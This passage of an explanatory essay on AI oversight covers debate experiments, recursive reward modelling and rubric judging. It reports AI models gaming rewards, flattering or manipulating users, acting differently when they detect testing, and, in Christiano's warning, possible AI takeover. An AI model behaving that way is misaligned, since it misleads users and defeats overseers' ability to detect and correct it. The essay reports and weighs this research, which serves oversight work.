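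*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same collection of passages and questions as Wen and colleagues. Two models argued for opposing answers before judges who could not read the passages, and supported their arguments with quotations that a program had checked. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. People who can't check a source can therefore judge claims about it quite well if someone has a reason to expose errors.

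But Wen and colleagues point out that most such research has not tested whether AI assistance helps with the subtle, misleading errors that training on approval may produce. An AI assistant can miss these errors too, as GPT-4o-mini did when it let the model talk people out of booking. The more recent critic in RLAC relied on an outside check to settle its objections, and much open-ended work has no such check.

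#### Breaking large judgements into smaller ones

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of AI assistance, called recursive reward modelling. People first train agents on tasks they can judge well. These agents then help people judge harder tasks, so that they can train more capable agents, and the process repeats. For the market report, one agent might compare the figures with their sources, another might look for the weakest step in the argument, and a third might list the options the report left out. The manager would read their findings and then judge the report.

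The method assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it, and that mistakes at one level do not grow at the next. Suppose a verdict depends on 20 smaller judgements, each of which is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. The person at the top may catch some of the mistakes, but she needs the agents because she cannot check everything herself.

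The rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues test part of this idea, because they also split one large judgement into many small ones. Rubrics helped the judges, but answers that met more of the criteria were sometimes worse as a whole. A report can likewise have correct figures and a sound argument for each claim but answer the wrong question. These experiments used only AI judges, so they don't measure how well people would combine the smaller judgements.

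### Christiano's warning and the case against it

Paul Christiano led the research that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from people's comparisons. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he thinks a takeover within a year is possible but much less likely than not.

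Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that models can detect when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that has learned to pursue high scores might eventually learn that controlling whoever assigns the scores is the surest way to get them.

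None of the experiments described here found a model trying to do that. A model can learn to exploit a faulty reward by writing trivial tests or flattering a user without acquiring any goal beyond the task. Developers also find and fix many of these faults. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, Cursor corrected the rewards that had taught Composer to ask needless questions, and Chandna and colleagues' repairs made a model more accurate instead of more misleading. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that people could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, at least for now.

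In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano agrees that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He says the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves as they become more capable.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long people will remain able to find the faults. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for users to notice over a weekend. Williams and colleagues' model treated 98% of its users well and looked normal on standard tests, so a developer would have had to read its conversations with the other 2% to discover what it had learned.
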